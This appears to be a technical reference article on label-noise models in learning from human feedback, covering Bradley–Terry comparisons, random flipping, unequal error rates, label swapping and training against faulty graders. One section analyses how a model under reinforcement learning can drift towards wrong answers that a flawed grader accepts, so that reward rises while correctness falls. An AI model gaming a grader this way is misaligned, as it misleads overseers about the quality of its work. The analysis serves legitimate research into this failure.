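# Noise models for corrupted labels in learning from human feedback: flipping, swapping and the alternatives

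## What is a noise model, and why does learning from human feedback need one?

Learning from human feedback is a way of training an AI system when nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour. People judge examples of what the system does, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the system is then trained to score well on those predictions. Developers use the method on chatbots and simulated robots. People sometimes make mistakes when they judge, and these mistakes enter the training data. A noise model specifies how likely each possible label is to end up in the dataset, given the label an error-free judge would choose.

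### From video clips to a reward model

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The person picked the better clip, called the two equal, or said they could not compare them, in which case the researchers left the pair out. A neural network, called the reward model, learned from these answers to assign a reward to each moment of behaviour. At the same time, the robot trained to collect as much predicted reward as it could. With 900 answers, which took less than an hour to give, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips.

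On the standard tasks, paid contractors averaged three to five seconds per answer, and some answered thousands. Anyone answering that many questions that quickly will get some wrong, and the errors aren't marked in the dataset. The clean label is the one an error-free judge would give, and the observed label is the one in the training data, right or wrong. The reward model trains only on observed labels.

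A label can be called clean only relative to one judge or one agreed standard, because some questions have several right answers. *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) uses a small dataset in which two types of user agree on the best and the worst of four pets but disagree about whether cats are better than dogs. The answer "the cat is better" is correct for one type and an error for the other. A noise model fitted to their pooled answers would count this honest disagreement as error.

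### Four forms of feedback

A label can be a number. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) uses ratings from 1 to 10. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) uses the return, which is the total reward over a trajectory (one recorded stretch of behaviour). A label can also be a choice between two items, as in the clip experiment, or a ranking of several. The simplest label is a pass or fail verdict on a single item. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) groups such verdicts with numeric scores for an episode, sometimes under the name "critique".

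Forms of human feedback differ in how a label can be wrong. A rating that should be 7 may be recorded as 6 or as 1. The size of the error matters because reward models usually learn from ratings by minimising squared error, so an error of six points counts 36 times as much as an error of one. If a judge has to choose between two items, the only possible error is choosing the wrong one. A judge giving a pass-or-fail verdict can pass bad work or fail good work, and may make one error more often than the other. In a ranking, one misplaced item can be in the wrong order relative to several others.

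Numerical scores carry the most information, but people are not very good at giving them. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found it much easier for people to be consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn from comparisons, a reward model needs an assumption that links rewards to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If clip A has total reward $R_A$ and clip B has total reward $R_B$, then

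$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}} = \sigma(R_A - R_B), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here σ is the logistic function. The probability that the person prefers A depends only on the difference between the two rewards. (The worked numbers from here on were calculated for this reference from invented inputs, and no paper reports them.) If A has a reward of 3 and B a reward of 1, the difference is 2, and the model gives an 88% chance that the person prefers A. Rewards of 13 and 11 give the same result. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 5 gives 99.3%.

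Training adjusts the predicted rewards $\hat r$ so as to make the observed choices probable. For each pair the loss is

$$-\log \sigma(\hat r_{\text{chosen}} - \hat r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

Wrong labels harm training through this formula. If the reward model correctly predicts that A beats B by 2, the loss is 0.13 when the observed label agrees and 2.13, about seventeen times as much, when the label is wrong. With a predicted difference of 10, the loss is almost zero for a correct label and 10 for a wrong one. One wrong label on an obvious pair therefore weakens a confident prediction more than a great many correct labels strengthen it.

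The Bradley–Terry model allows for some error. When the rewards of two clips differ by 2, it gives the person a 12% chance of picking the worse one. But this chance shrinks towards zero as the difference grows, and Christiano and colleagues thought that people sometimes make mistakes even on easy pairs. They therefore assumed that the person answers uniformly at random 10% of the time. The probability of preferring A becomes $0.9\,\sigma(R_A-R_B)+0.05$, which never falls below 5%, so the loss on a single label (the negative log of its probability) never exceeds about 3.0.

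That assumption is already a noise model, and it shows how easy noise models are to misreport. A flip changes one label to another value without reference to any other item's label, and the flip rate, ε, is the probability of a flip. Random answers to a two-way question are right half the time, so 10% random answers amount to a flip rate of 5%. Metz and colleagues describe the same assumption as a fixed 10% chance of mislabelling, implemented by switching the labels, which would produce twice as many errors.

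### The transition matrix

For labels that take a few fixed values, researchers write the noise model as a table. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, define the transition matrix T by its entries: $T_{i,j}$ is the probability that the observed label is j when the clean label is i. Imagine someone who marks recordings of a robot's landings as pass or fail:

| | Observed: pass | Observed: fail |
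|---|---|---|
| Clean: pass | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Clean: fail | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Each row adds up to 1. Suppose there are 1,000 recordings, of which 300 deserve a pass. The base rate, π, is the share of clean labels that are positive, here 0.3. On average, the judge passes 270 of the 300 good landings and 140 of the 700 bad ones, so the dataset holds 410 passes instead of 300. The judge erred on 17% of the recordings, but 34% of the observed passes are wrong.

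The table grows when there are more than two possible labels. In the symmetric version, which Wei and colleagues give for K classes, a label stays correct with probability 1 − ε and changes to each wrong value with probability ε/(K − 1). On a ten-point rating scale with ε = 0.18, each of the nine wrong ratings has a 2% chance.

Using a single table of error probabilities for the whole dataset assumes that every bad landing is equally likely to be labeled good. Wei and colleagues write T(X) for the general case, in which the probabilities may vary with the item X. The error probability may then be close to one half for a landing half hidden behind an obstacle and close to zero for an obvious crash.

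### Two uses of a noise model

The first use of a noise model is to corrupt good data on purpose. A researcher takes labels treated as clean, changes some of them by a rule, trains a model on the result and measures how much worse the model performs. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) do this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* with 40,000 pairs of chatbot answers, at noise rates from 10% to 40%. Early and colleagues do it by swapping return labels between trajectories.

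The other use of a noise model is to learn better from data that already contain errors. The labels come from real people, the researcher assumes a rule for their errors, and the training procedure accounts for those errors. The clip experiment used a noise model this way, adding no errors to the labels but assuming that 10% of the answers were random when fitting the reward model.

A researcher running a robustness test chooses the noise model, but one correcting for errors in people's labels has to guess it. A correction can do very well in a test that uses the noise model it assumes, then fail on people whose errors follow a different one. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, found something close to this in simulation. Most earlier work had spread errors evenly over the data. When errors instead depended on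 features of the behaviour, a leading noise-resistant method lost much of its performance in some settings, and a method with no protection against noise beat it in most of them.

### Oracle labels and what they leave out

Most robustness tests get their labels from an oracle instead of people. The oracle is a known reward function, so when the task is to compare two clips, it picks the one that earns more true reward. Early and colleagues give cost as their reason for using one. For work on noise, a more important advantage is that the clean labels are known. Researchers can't be certain which of a real rater's labels are wrong, but with an oracle they can corrupt exactly one label in five and then score the trained agent by the true reward.

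Early and colleagues list three ways their oracle differs from a human judge. The oracle gives exact returns, whereas people find cruder judgements easier to give. It labels everything, whereas human labels are expensive and therefore few. It also makes no mistakes. Their noise experiment addresses only the last difference.

Christiano and colleagues compared human labels directly with an oracle's. On simulated robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as the oracle's to equally efficient. On most of the Atari games, they did as well as the same number of oracle labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer oracle labels. That gap doesn't measure the human error rate, because the researchers suspected that disagreement between contractors and an uneven pace of labelling also contributed. On one task, a four-legged walker, human labels clearly beat the oracle's,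 apparently because the labellers were told to prefer a robot that stands upright, a useful hint the oracle didn't provide.

Oracles also label more regularly than people do. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) compares simulated ratings with those of eight participants. The simulated teacher gives similar ratings to trajectories with similar returns, which the participants often did not do, although the reward models trained on their ratings worked nearly as well. Simulated datasets may also omit the hard cases. Metz and colleagues drop every pair whose rewards differ by less than a tenth of the standard deviation of returns, and these are presumably the pairs that people would most often get wrong.

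### What an error may depend on

Noise models fall into families according to what decides whether a label goes wrong. The landing judge can illustrate all of them.

| An error may depend on | Example | Name used here |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The judge presses the wrong button on one recording in twenty, whichever it is | Random flipping |
| The clean label | The judge passes 20% of bad landings but fails only 10% of good ones | Class-conditional noise |
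| The other labels | Two recordings trade verdicts because someone misaligned two rows of a spreadsheet | Swapping |
| The item | The judge errs mostly on landings at the edge of the picture | Item-dependent noise |
| An adversary's aim | Someone changes the 50 verdicts that will harm the robot's training most | Adversarial corruption |

A single transition matrix describes the first two rows completely, and a matrix that varies with the item describes item-dependent noise. Matrices describe swapping less well, because a matrix applies to each item separately and cannot express that when one recording loses its pass, another must gain it.

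Statisticians have terms for part of this, borrowed from the study of missing data, but they define them inconsistently. In *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025), labels are "noisy completely at random" if errors depend on neither the label nor the item, "noisy at random" if they depend only on the label, and "noisy not at random" if they depend on both. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) keeps the three names but moves item-dependent errors into the second category and reserves the third for adversaries, while noting that no such three-way division is universally accepted. "Noisy not at random" can therefore refer to honest mistakes or deliberate corruption, depending on the paper. The descriptive names in the table avoid this ambiguity.

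### Three meanings of "swap"

"Swap" is a worse term because it covers three different operations. For example, a judge might compare two pairs of clips. In pair 1 the judge sees A and then B, and A is better, so the clean label is "first". In pair 2 the judge sees C and then D, and D is better, so the clean label is "second".

| Operation | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | first (A) | second (D) | Both labels correct |
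| Exchange the labels of the two pairs | second (B) | first (C) | Both wrong; still one "first" and one "second" |
| Exchange chosen and rejected within pair 1 | second (B) | second (D) | One wrong; now two "seconds" |
| Show pair 1 as B, then A | second (A), if the judge is consistent | second (D) | No error |

From here on, a swap means an exchange of labels between two different items, and the swap level, q, is the fraction of items whose labels are exchanged. Early and colleagues use the word in this sense, and say they chose swapping because it preserves the marginal label distribution, which is how often each label value occurs in the dataset.

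Exchanging "chosen" and "rejected" within one pair is a flip, whatever a paper calls it. Duan and colleagues, who call it both "flipping" and "swapping", do it to a fixed share of pairs selected at random. Kim and Kim do it to every pair that a user has judged. This creates an imaginary user with exactly opposite tastes, whom they use to train a model of individual preferences, not to represent noise.

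The effect of swapping labels between records also depends on the data format. Many preference datasets store the chosen answer in one column and the rejected answer in another. Every record then has the same implicit label, "the first one is better", so a swap changes nothing. A swap needs labels that differ between records, such as returns, ratings, verdicts, or choices between clips in a fixed order.

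Reversing the order of presentation tests the judge without corrupting any label. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four language models compare pairs of news summaries in both orders. Their "swap-flip rate" is the share of pairs for which the judge picked the same position both times, and so preferred a different summary each time. When judges could not declare a tie, the rate ranged from 24% to 53%, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. One of the two verdicts on such a pair must be wrong, so the test can reveal errors without clean labels.

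## What does random flipping do to the labels and to the model trained on them?

Random flipping, which reverses each label with the same probability ε, is the simplest of these noise models. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird introduced it to learning theory in *Learning from Noisy Examples* (1988). Their learner sees examples that a hidden rule has labeled positive or negative, with some of the labels then flipped at random. They proved that if ε is below one half, a learner with enough examples can get arbitrarily close to the hidden rule by choosing the candidate rule that disagrees with the fewest observed labels. Their bound on the number of examples grows as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, so a flip rate of 10% calls for about 1.6 times as many examples as clean labels would, 30% for about 6 times as many, and 45% for 100 times as many.

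### Where the factor 1 − 2ε comes from

The factor 1 − 2ε follows from counting the ways to get a positive label. (The formula is standard. The worked examples from here to the experiments are this reference's own, and no paper reports them.) Among all the items that look alike to the model, let p be the share whose clean label is positive. An observed positive is either a clean positive that survived or a clean negative that flipped, so the share of observed positives is

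$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p.$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$\tilde p - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac12\right).$$

Flipping therefore pulls every probability towards one half by the same proportion.

| Clean probability | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.5 | 0.34 |
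| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.5 | 0.62 |

Below ε = 0.5, an item that was more likely positive than negative remains so, and the items stay in the same order. A classifier that only has to say "pass" or "fail" could therefore learn the right answers from flipped labels without knowing that anyone had flipped them. At ε = 0.5 every column entry is the same and the labels carry no information about the items. Above 0.5 the order reverses, and a model that trusts the labels learns the opposite of the truth. (Flipping also changes the overall share of positive labels, except when that share is one half.)

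The probabilities above are exact, but a model has to estimate them from a limited number of labels. With 1,000 clean labels on similar items, a share of 0.6 is easy to distinguish from 0.5. Flipping each label with probability ε = 0.4 lowers the expected share to 0.52, and the count will then fall below 500 by chance about 10% of the time. A large neural network can also memorise individual wrong labels, which the formula does not account for.

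### Flipped comparisons compress reward gaps

A reward model needs more than the right side of one half, because it turns probabilities into rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a true reward gap Δ between two clips gives a probability σ(Δ) of preferring the better one. Flipping changes this to ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ). If the reward model ignores the flips and fits that probability, the gap it learns is

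$$\hat\Delta = \log\frac{\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta)}{1-\varepsilon-(1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta)}.$$

With ε = 0.1:

| True gap | Clean probability | Observed probability | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 68.5% | 0.78 |
| 1.5 | 81.8% | 75.4% | 1.12 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 86.2% | 1.83 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 89.5% | 2.14 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 90.0% | 2.20 |

At a flip rate ε of 10%, small gaps shrink to about 1 − 2ε, or 80%, of their true size. Large gaps shrink far more, because one label in ten is flipped however obvious the choice is. No fitted gap can exceed log((1 − ε)/ε), which is log 9, or about 2.2, at a flip rate of 10%, 1.39 at 20% and 0.41 at 40%.

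The compressed gaps also don't add up. Suppose three clips have rewards of 0, 1.5 and 3. The flipped labels imply a gap of 1.12 between the worst and middle clips and the same gap between the middle and best, for a total of 2.24. But direct comparisons of the worst and best clips imply a gap of 1.83, so no single reward function fits all three label probabilities. If each pair has equally many labels, training gives a compromise of about 1.01 for each of the smaller gaps and 2.02 for the gap between worst and best.

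The compromise keeps the three clips in order, but sparser comparisons can break the order. If a fourth clip has a reward of 10 and annotators compare it only with the clip worth 0, its fitted reward is 2.20. If the clip worth 3 gets its score through the two small steps, its fitted reward is 2.24, so the reward model ranks it above a clip worth 7 more. Comparing these two clips directly would help, but collecting more labels on the same pairs would not.

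Such gaps in the comparisons are normal. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* that each chatbot answer typically appears in only one comparison. The scores of answers from different pairs are then connected only through the features the network detects in both. A network that scores by shared features has less freedom than the four separate scores in the example, so such reversals may be rare in practice. Still, the example shows that flipping preserves the ordering in each pair's probability but not necessarily in the fitted rewards.

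Compressed rewards can still be in the right order, and Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only that. This is correct for picking the best of several answers, but the right order may not be enough when training averages over outcomes. Suppose one robot always earns 1.5 and another earns 3.2 half the time and otherwise nothing. The second has the higher true average, 1.6. If the reward model learned each outcome by comparison with a clip worth 0, at ε = 0.1, the learned averages are 1.12 and 0.94, and training favours the wrong robot. Chatbot training usually also penalises drifting away from the starting model. When all the reward gaps shrink by a fifth, the same penalty has a quarter more weight relative to the reward, so the chatbot changes less.

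### Experiments that flip preference labels

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) measures compression most directly. Wu flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels in HH, a public set of chatbot comparisons from Anthropic, and called these flips "swapping". Wu then trained two reward models on the results: DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters and five random seeds, and Gemma-2-2B, with 2 billion parameters and three seeds. The mean gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers fell to half its clean-label value at a flip rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Accuracy, the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, dropped by only 0.9 points at a flip rate of 10%, and DeBERTa's stayed above 61% until the flip rate reached 30%.

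The formula above predicts the pattern correctly but the numbers only roughly. It implies that small gaps halve at a flip rate of 25% and a gap of 3 halves at about 15%, which is consistent with DeBERTa's 16.3%. Gemma's 32.6% is higher than the formula allows for any gap. The formula assumes that the model fits the flipped probabilities exactly, which a large network may not do after limited training.

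Checking only a reward model's accuracy misses much of the damage from flipped labels. Wu also tested how well the damaged models choose between answers. For each of 200 prompts, a chatbot wrote 64 candidate answers, a damaged reward model picked the one it scored highest, and a clean reward model, trained without added flips, scored the pick. The benefit of choosing shrank as the flip rate rose, and at 50% the picks were no better than random ones. Yet every damaged model gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew. At 50% flips, the scores also tracked answer length more closely than the clean model's did, so even a model trained on uninformative labels doesn't produce random scores.

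Other studies flip the labels used in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) reports the trained chatbot's win rate on HH and on UFB, a second set of comparisons, averaged over ten seeds. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports how often a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on HH ranks a pair correctly.

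| Flip rate | Signal left (1 − 2ε) | Win rate, HH | Win rate, UFB | Ranking accuracy, HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 84.5% | 60.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 0.8 | – | – | 62.3% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 81.8% | 58.3% | 62.9% |
| 30% | 0.4 | 81.5% | 57.0% | 58.5% |
| 40% | 0.2 | 79.6% | 55.5% | 57.0% |

At a flip rate of 40%, only a fifth of the signal remains, yet the win rates fall by just five points. This small drop is consistent with noise that weakens every preference without reversing any of them. It also makes random flipping a fairly easy test. If a method still works well with 40% of labels flipped at random, that shows it can average out errors that cancel, but it is little evidence that the method can handle errors that all point the same way.

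The 0% row isn't free of errors either. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), which tests reward models and chatbots at 0%, 20% and 40%, aptly calls these "manual flip rates", since the experimenter's flips are added to whatever mistakes the annotators made. When flips are independent, their factors multiply. If annotators had already flipped 20% of the labels at random, flipping another 20% would leave 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the signal, which corresponds to a total flip rate of 32%. (This calculation is this reference's own.) An experiment therefore measures the harm from additional flips.

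*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded preferences and replaced a share of the labels with random ones instead of flipping them. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell from 0.843 with clean labels to 0.757 with half replaced and 0.532 with all replaced. If the labels were binary, half of the replacements would be right by chance, so replacing 50% of the labels would flip only 25%. The 0.757 accuracy is therefore not evidence that a reward model can still learn when 50% of the labels are flipped.

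Sun and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with more than 12,000 training runs across six language models and two datasets. An existing reward model simulated the annotator. The researchers tested six noise levels, with between 5% and 38% of the 40,000 labels wrong, and used five seeds for each setting. The simulated annotator chose the better answer with probability σ(βΔ), so unlike uniform flips, its errors were frequent on close pairs and rare on obvious ones. The researchers varied β to set the overall error rate.

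An annotator who follows σ(βΔ) is a Bradley–Terry annotator whose rewards are all multiplied by β. With β = 0.5, true gaps of 1.5, 1.5 and 3 become 0.75, 0.75 and 1.5. Unlike the gaps produced by flipping, these still add up and have no ceiling. The Bradley–Terry reward model therefore makes a correct assumption about this noise, but that evidently doesn't guarantee the best result from a limited number of labels. Sun and colleagues found that it was better than ordinary classifiers, which predict for each answer separately whether it will win, only when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. As errors increased, it lost more than the classifiers did.

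In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) flipped labels that record which of two preferences is stronger, leaving the preferences themselves unchanged. Annotators see two preferences, such as "A over B" and "C over D", and say which is stronger. Training then pushes the reward gap of the stronger preference above that of the weaker one. The researchers flipped the strength labels at ε = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. As ε rose, the learned gaps matched the gaps in the dataset's scores less closely, and the chatbots won fewer comparisons. But one variant, which paired every preference with weaker ones, became slightly more accurate at predicting preferences, even at ε = 0.5, where the strength labels contain no information.

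Chittepu and colleagues conclude that this variant's high accuracy may come mainly from how it selects its pairs. This makes ε = 0.5 a useful control in any flipping experiment, because performance that remains at that setting cannot have come from the labels.

### When one error is more common than the other

So far both labels have flipped at the same rate. A judge who passes bad work more readily than failing good work needs two rates. The false-positive rate ρ₊ is the probability that something bad gets a pass, and the false-negative rate ρ₋ is the probability that something good gets a fail. The same counting as before gives

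$$\tilde p = \rho_+ + (1-\rho_+-\rho_-)\,p.$$

The factor J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋ replaces 1 − 2ε. Statisticians call it Youden's index, and it equals the probability that good work passes minus the probability that bad work passes. The judge is perfect when J = 1, good and bad work are equally likely to pass when J = 0, and bad work is more likely to pass than good work when J is negative.

Unequal flip rates preserve the order of the items whenever J is positive, but they move the decision boundary, which equal rates would leave at one half. The landing judge from the previous section passes 20% of bad landings and fails 10% of good ones, so J is 0.7. Observed passes outnumber observed fails when the clean probability of a pass exceeds (0.5 − 0.2)/0.7, or 0.43. A model trained on this judge's verdicts would therefore pass landings that are 45% likely to be good, and more data would make it do so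 more consistently.

Much of the recent work on unequal rates concerns automatic graders. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program replaces the human judge. It sets the reward by comparing a language model's final answer with an answer key or by running the model's code against a set of tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that some graders tend to reject correct answers while others tend to accept wrong ones. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based grader rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was about 0.90. A language model grading the same set rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its J was about 0.50.

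### What J predicts for training on a faulty grader

J matters so much here because of how the usual training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), uses rewards. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the grader marks each one. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes answers with a positive result more likely. False positives add ρ₊ to the expected reward of every answer, right or wrong, but subtracting the average removes it and leaves the difference in reward between right and wrong answers, multiplied by J.

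Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this into an equation for the course of training. If w is the probability that the model answers a given question wrongly, and s is the standard deviation of the observed rewards, then w changes at a rate proportional to

$$-\frac{J}{s}\,w^2(1-w)^2.$$

Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J alone determines the direction. When J is above zero, wrong answers die out, and noise only delays this. When J is zero, nothing changes on average, and when J is below zero, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues checked the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python code while corrupting the test results. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

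The prediction that noise affects only the speed of training holds when training is unlimited and has no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Real training stops, so slower learning can leave the final model worse. Gupta and Joshi report that the kind of error also mattered in the same experiments. At J = 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

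The standard deviation s may account for some of that difference. In an invented example, calculated for this reference, a model gets 90% of its answers wrong. With ρ₊ = 0.1 and ρ₋ = 0.6, the grader passes few answers, s is 0.34 and J/s is 0.89. Swapping the two rates raises s to 0.48 and lowers J/s to 0.62. False positives therefore slow a weak model more, and by the same arithmetic false negatives slow a strong one more. A short training run that starts from a weak model mostly shows the effect of false positives.

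Some results do not fit the equation. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics test although the grader's verdicts were flipped on 40% of the questions. With clean verdicts it reached 75.85%. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, where J is 0.4 and the equation predicts slow improvement. In another study, a Qwen model specialised in mathematics gained 21.4 points from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Researchers disagree about the cause. The model may have seen the test problems before, or the training algorithm may amplify existing behaviours that happen to help. Either way, improvement at J = 0 does not necessarily mean that the model learned from the verdicts.

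### A test with two error rates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, varied both error rates while training Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems. They measured the model's average test score on 90 other problems, using correct test results. In the main experiment, they randomly decided for each group of answers whether to reverse every test result in the group, which makes the two error rates equal. In a further experiment, they randomly decided, separately for each group, whether to turn all passes into fails and whether to turn all fails into passes. They set each of these two rates to 0.05, 0.15, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50, giving 25 combinations.

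The untrained model scored 0.487, and training with correct results brought it to a peak of 0.900. When the two rates were equal, the peaks were:

| Both error rates | J | Two decisions (one seed) | One decision (three or four seeds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.892 | 0.888 |
| 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.899 | 0.892 |
| 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.869 | 0.880 |
| 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.851 | 0.817 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.781 | 0.599 |

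Both models in the bottom row improved on their starting score of 0.487, even though J = 0 should have left them there. Without that starting score, the row would look like a modest loss in one column and a severe one in the other. The models probably improved mainly because Plesner and colleagues did not corrupt one rule. An answer without a properly marked block of code always received −0.25, so the model could still learn to format its answers. The measured score includes that penalty too, so better formatting alone raises it. Each figure is also the best score that a run reached at any point, which overstates how well a noisy run performed.

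The gap between 0.781 and 0.599 is harder to interpret. With a single decision at a rate of 0.50, half the groups train the model in the right direction and half in the opposite direction. With two decisions, each of these happens in a quarter of the groups. In the remaining half, all the test results are identical, so only the format penalty distinguishes the answers. Misleading updates are therefore rarer with two decisions, which could help. But the 0.781 comes from two records of the same seed, and the 0.599 comes from four seeds with a standard deviation of 0.113.

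Plesner and colleagues show that their 25 combinations of error rates cannot settle whether false positives or false negatives do more harm. GRPO compares answers only within a group, so turning all of a group's passes into fails has the same effect as turning all its fails into passes, because either way all the answers look equally good. Exchanging the two rates therefore changes the training signal only by tiny differences connected with the format penalty. A false-negative rate of 0.50 with a false-positive rate of 0.05 gave a peak of 0.896, and the reverse gave 0.878, but this difference is due to chance.

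Flipping whole groups also harms the model less than flipping test results independently. In the comparison of noise types, at a rate of 10%, deciding once per group whether to flip all its results gave a peak of 0.891, while independent flips gave 0.854. In both cases, the expected reward of each answer is ε plus (1 − 2ε) times the clean reward. But independent flips change the ranking of answers within a group, while a group decision either keeps the ranking or reverses it. The comparison used six seeds for the group decisions and two for the independent flips.

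### When reward rises and correctness falls

The equation with J assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. Real graders tend to accept particular wrong answers every time, such as a program that fails only on inputs the tests leave out. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when training on such a grader makes the model worse. They assume that the grader accepts every correct answer and always gives the same verdict on the same answer.

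Let a be the probability that the grader accepts the model's answer, and h the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The average reward is a, and the probability of a correct answer is a(1 − h). Writing a dot for the rate of change, correctness falls when

$$a\,\dot h > (1-h)\,\dot a.$$

The left side of the inequality is the correctness lost because a growing share of accepted answers are wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained because the grader accepts more answers overall. Moya and colleagues prove that reward rises while correctness falls over some stretch of training if and only if this inequality holds at some moment.

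Suppose, again with invented numbers, that acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while the wrong share of accepted answers rises from 10% to 30%. Reward rises by ten points, but correct answers fall from 45% to 42%. This decline would not be detected by checking whether J is near zero. The grader accepted 9% of wrong answers at the start and 31% at the end, so J fell from 0.91 to 0.69. The grader did not change, but the model moved towards the wrong answers that the grader accepts.

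Two effects determine whether the wrong share grows or shrinks. First, accepted errors earn reward, which makes the model more likely to produce them, and this effect strengthens as they become more common. Second, training makes correct answers more likely relative to rejected ones, and how this changes the wrong share depends on what right and wrong answers have in common. The wrong share grows faster if the same changes favour accepted errors even more than correct answers. If they favour correct answers over accepted errors, they can outweigh the first effect and shrink the wrong share.

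Moya and colleagues prove that the training record of questions, answers and verdicts would look the same whether or not some accepted answers were wrong, so someone has to check accepted answers independently to detect the problem. In their experiment with a language model, reward rose as correctness fell, and a correction based on checking some of the answers reversed the decline in correctness.

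Not every faulty grader has this effect. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models on programming problems whose tests let some wrong programs pass, without adding artificial noise. Wrong programs that passed did not become more common in any of its three families of runs, and in one they became slightly rarer. Gupta and Joshi report that the weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on separate problems by only 0.20. Nearly half of the undeserved reward still went to programs with real bugs, and most of it came from a limited set of tasks that the researchers could identify in advance.

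## What does label swapping do, and what does it preserve?

Flipping a pass-or-fail verdict is easy to define because the verdict has only one wrong value. A numeric return, such as 37, has many possible wrong values, so a researcher who wants to corrupt returns has to decide where the wrong numbers come from. Swapping takes them from other trajectories in the same dataset.

### The procedure on six trajectories

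The researcher sets a swap level q, selects that fraction of the trajectories at random, sorts the selected ones into random pairs and exchanges the two labels in each pair. All the other trajectories keep their labels. With six trajectories and q = 1/3, one pair trades returns. (This example and the derivations that build on it are this reference's own, and no paper reports them.)

| Trajectory | Clean return | Observed return if B and E trade | Average observed return over all 15 possible trades |
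|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| B | 10 | 50 | 18 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| D | 40 | 40 | 36 |
| E | 50 | 10 | 42 |
| F | 60 | 60 | 48 |

After B and E swap returns, the dataset holds the same six numbers in a different order. The mean is still 30, the standard deviation is still 21.6 and the returns still run from 0 to 60. The median, the histogram and anything else that depends only on the labels' values, not on their order, are also unchanged. But the correlation between clean and observed returns has dropped from 1 to 0.43.

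Swapping leaves the histogram of labels unchanged, which makes experiments easier to interpret. A reward model that ignores the trajectories and always predicts 30 has the same squared error, 467, at every swap level q. If another model's error rises with q, the cause is the weaker link between trajectories and labels, since the labels are no more spread out than before. However, nobody can detect swaps from the histogram.

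Swapping preserves the distribution of labels only for the dataset as a whole. Suppose trajectories A, B and C come from a weak robot with an average return of 10, and D, E and F come from a strong one with an average of 50. Swapping the labels of B and E changes the averages to 23.3 and 36.7, which shrinks the difference between the robots by two thirds. A researcher who wants to keep each robot's distribution has to swap labels only between trajectories from the same robot.

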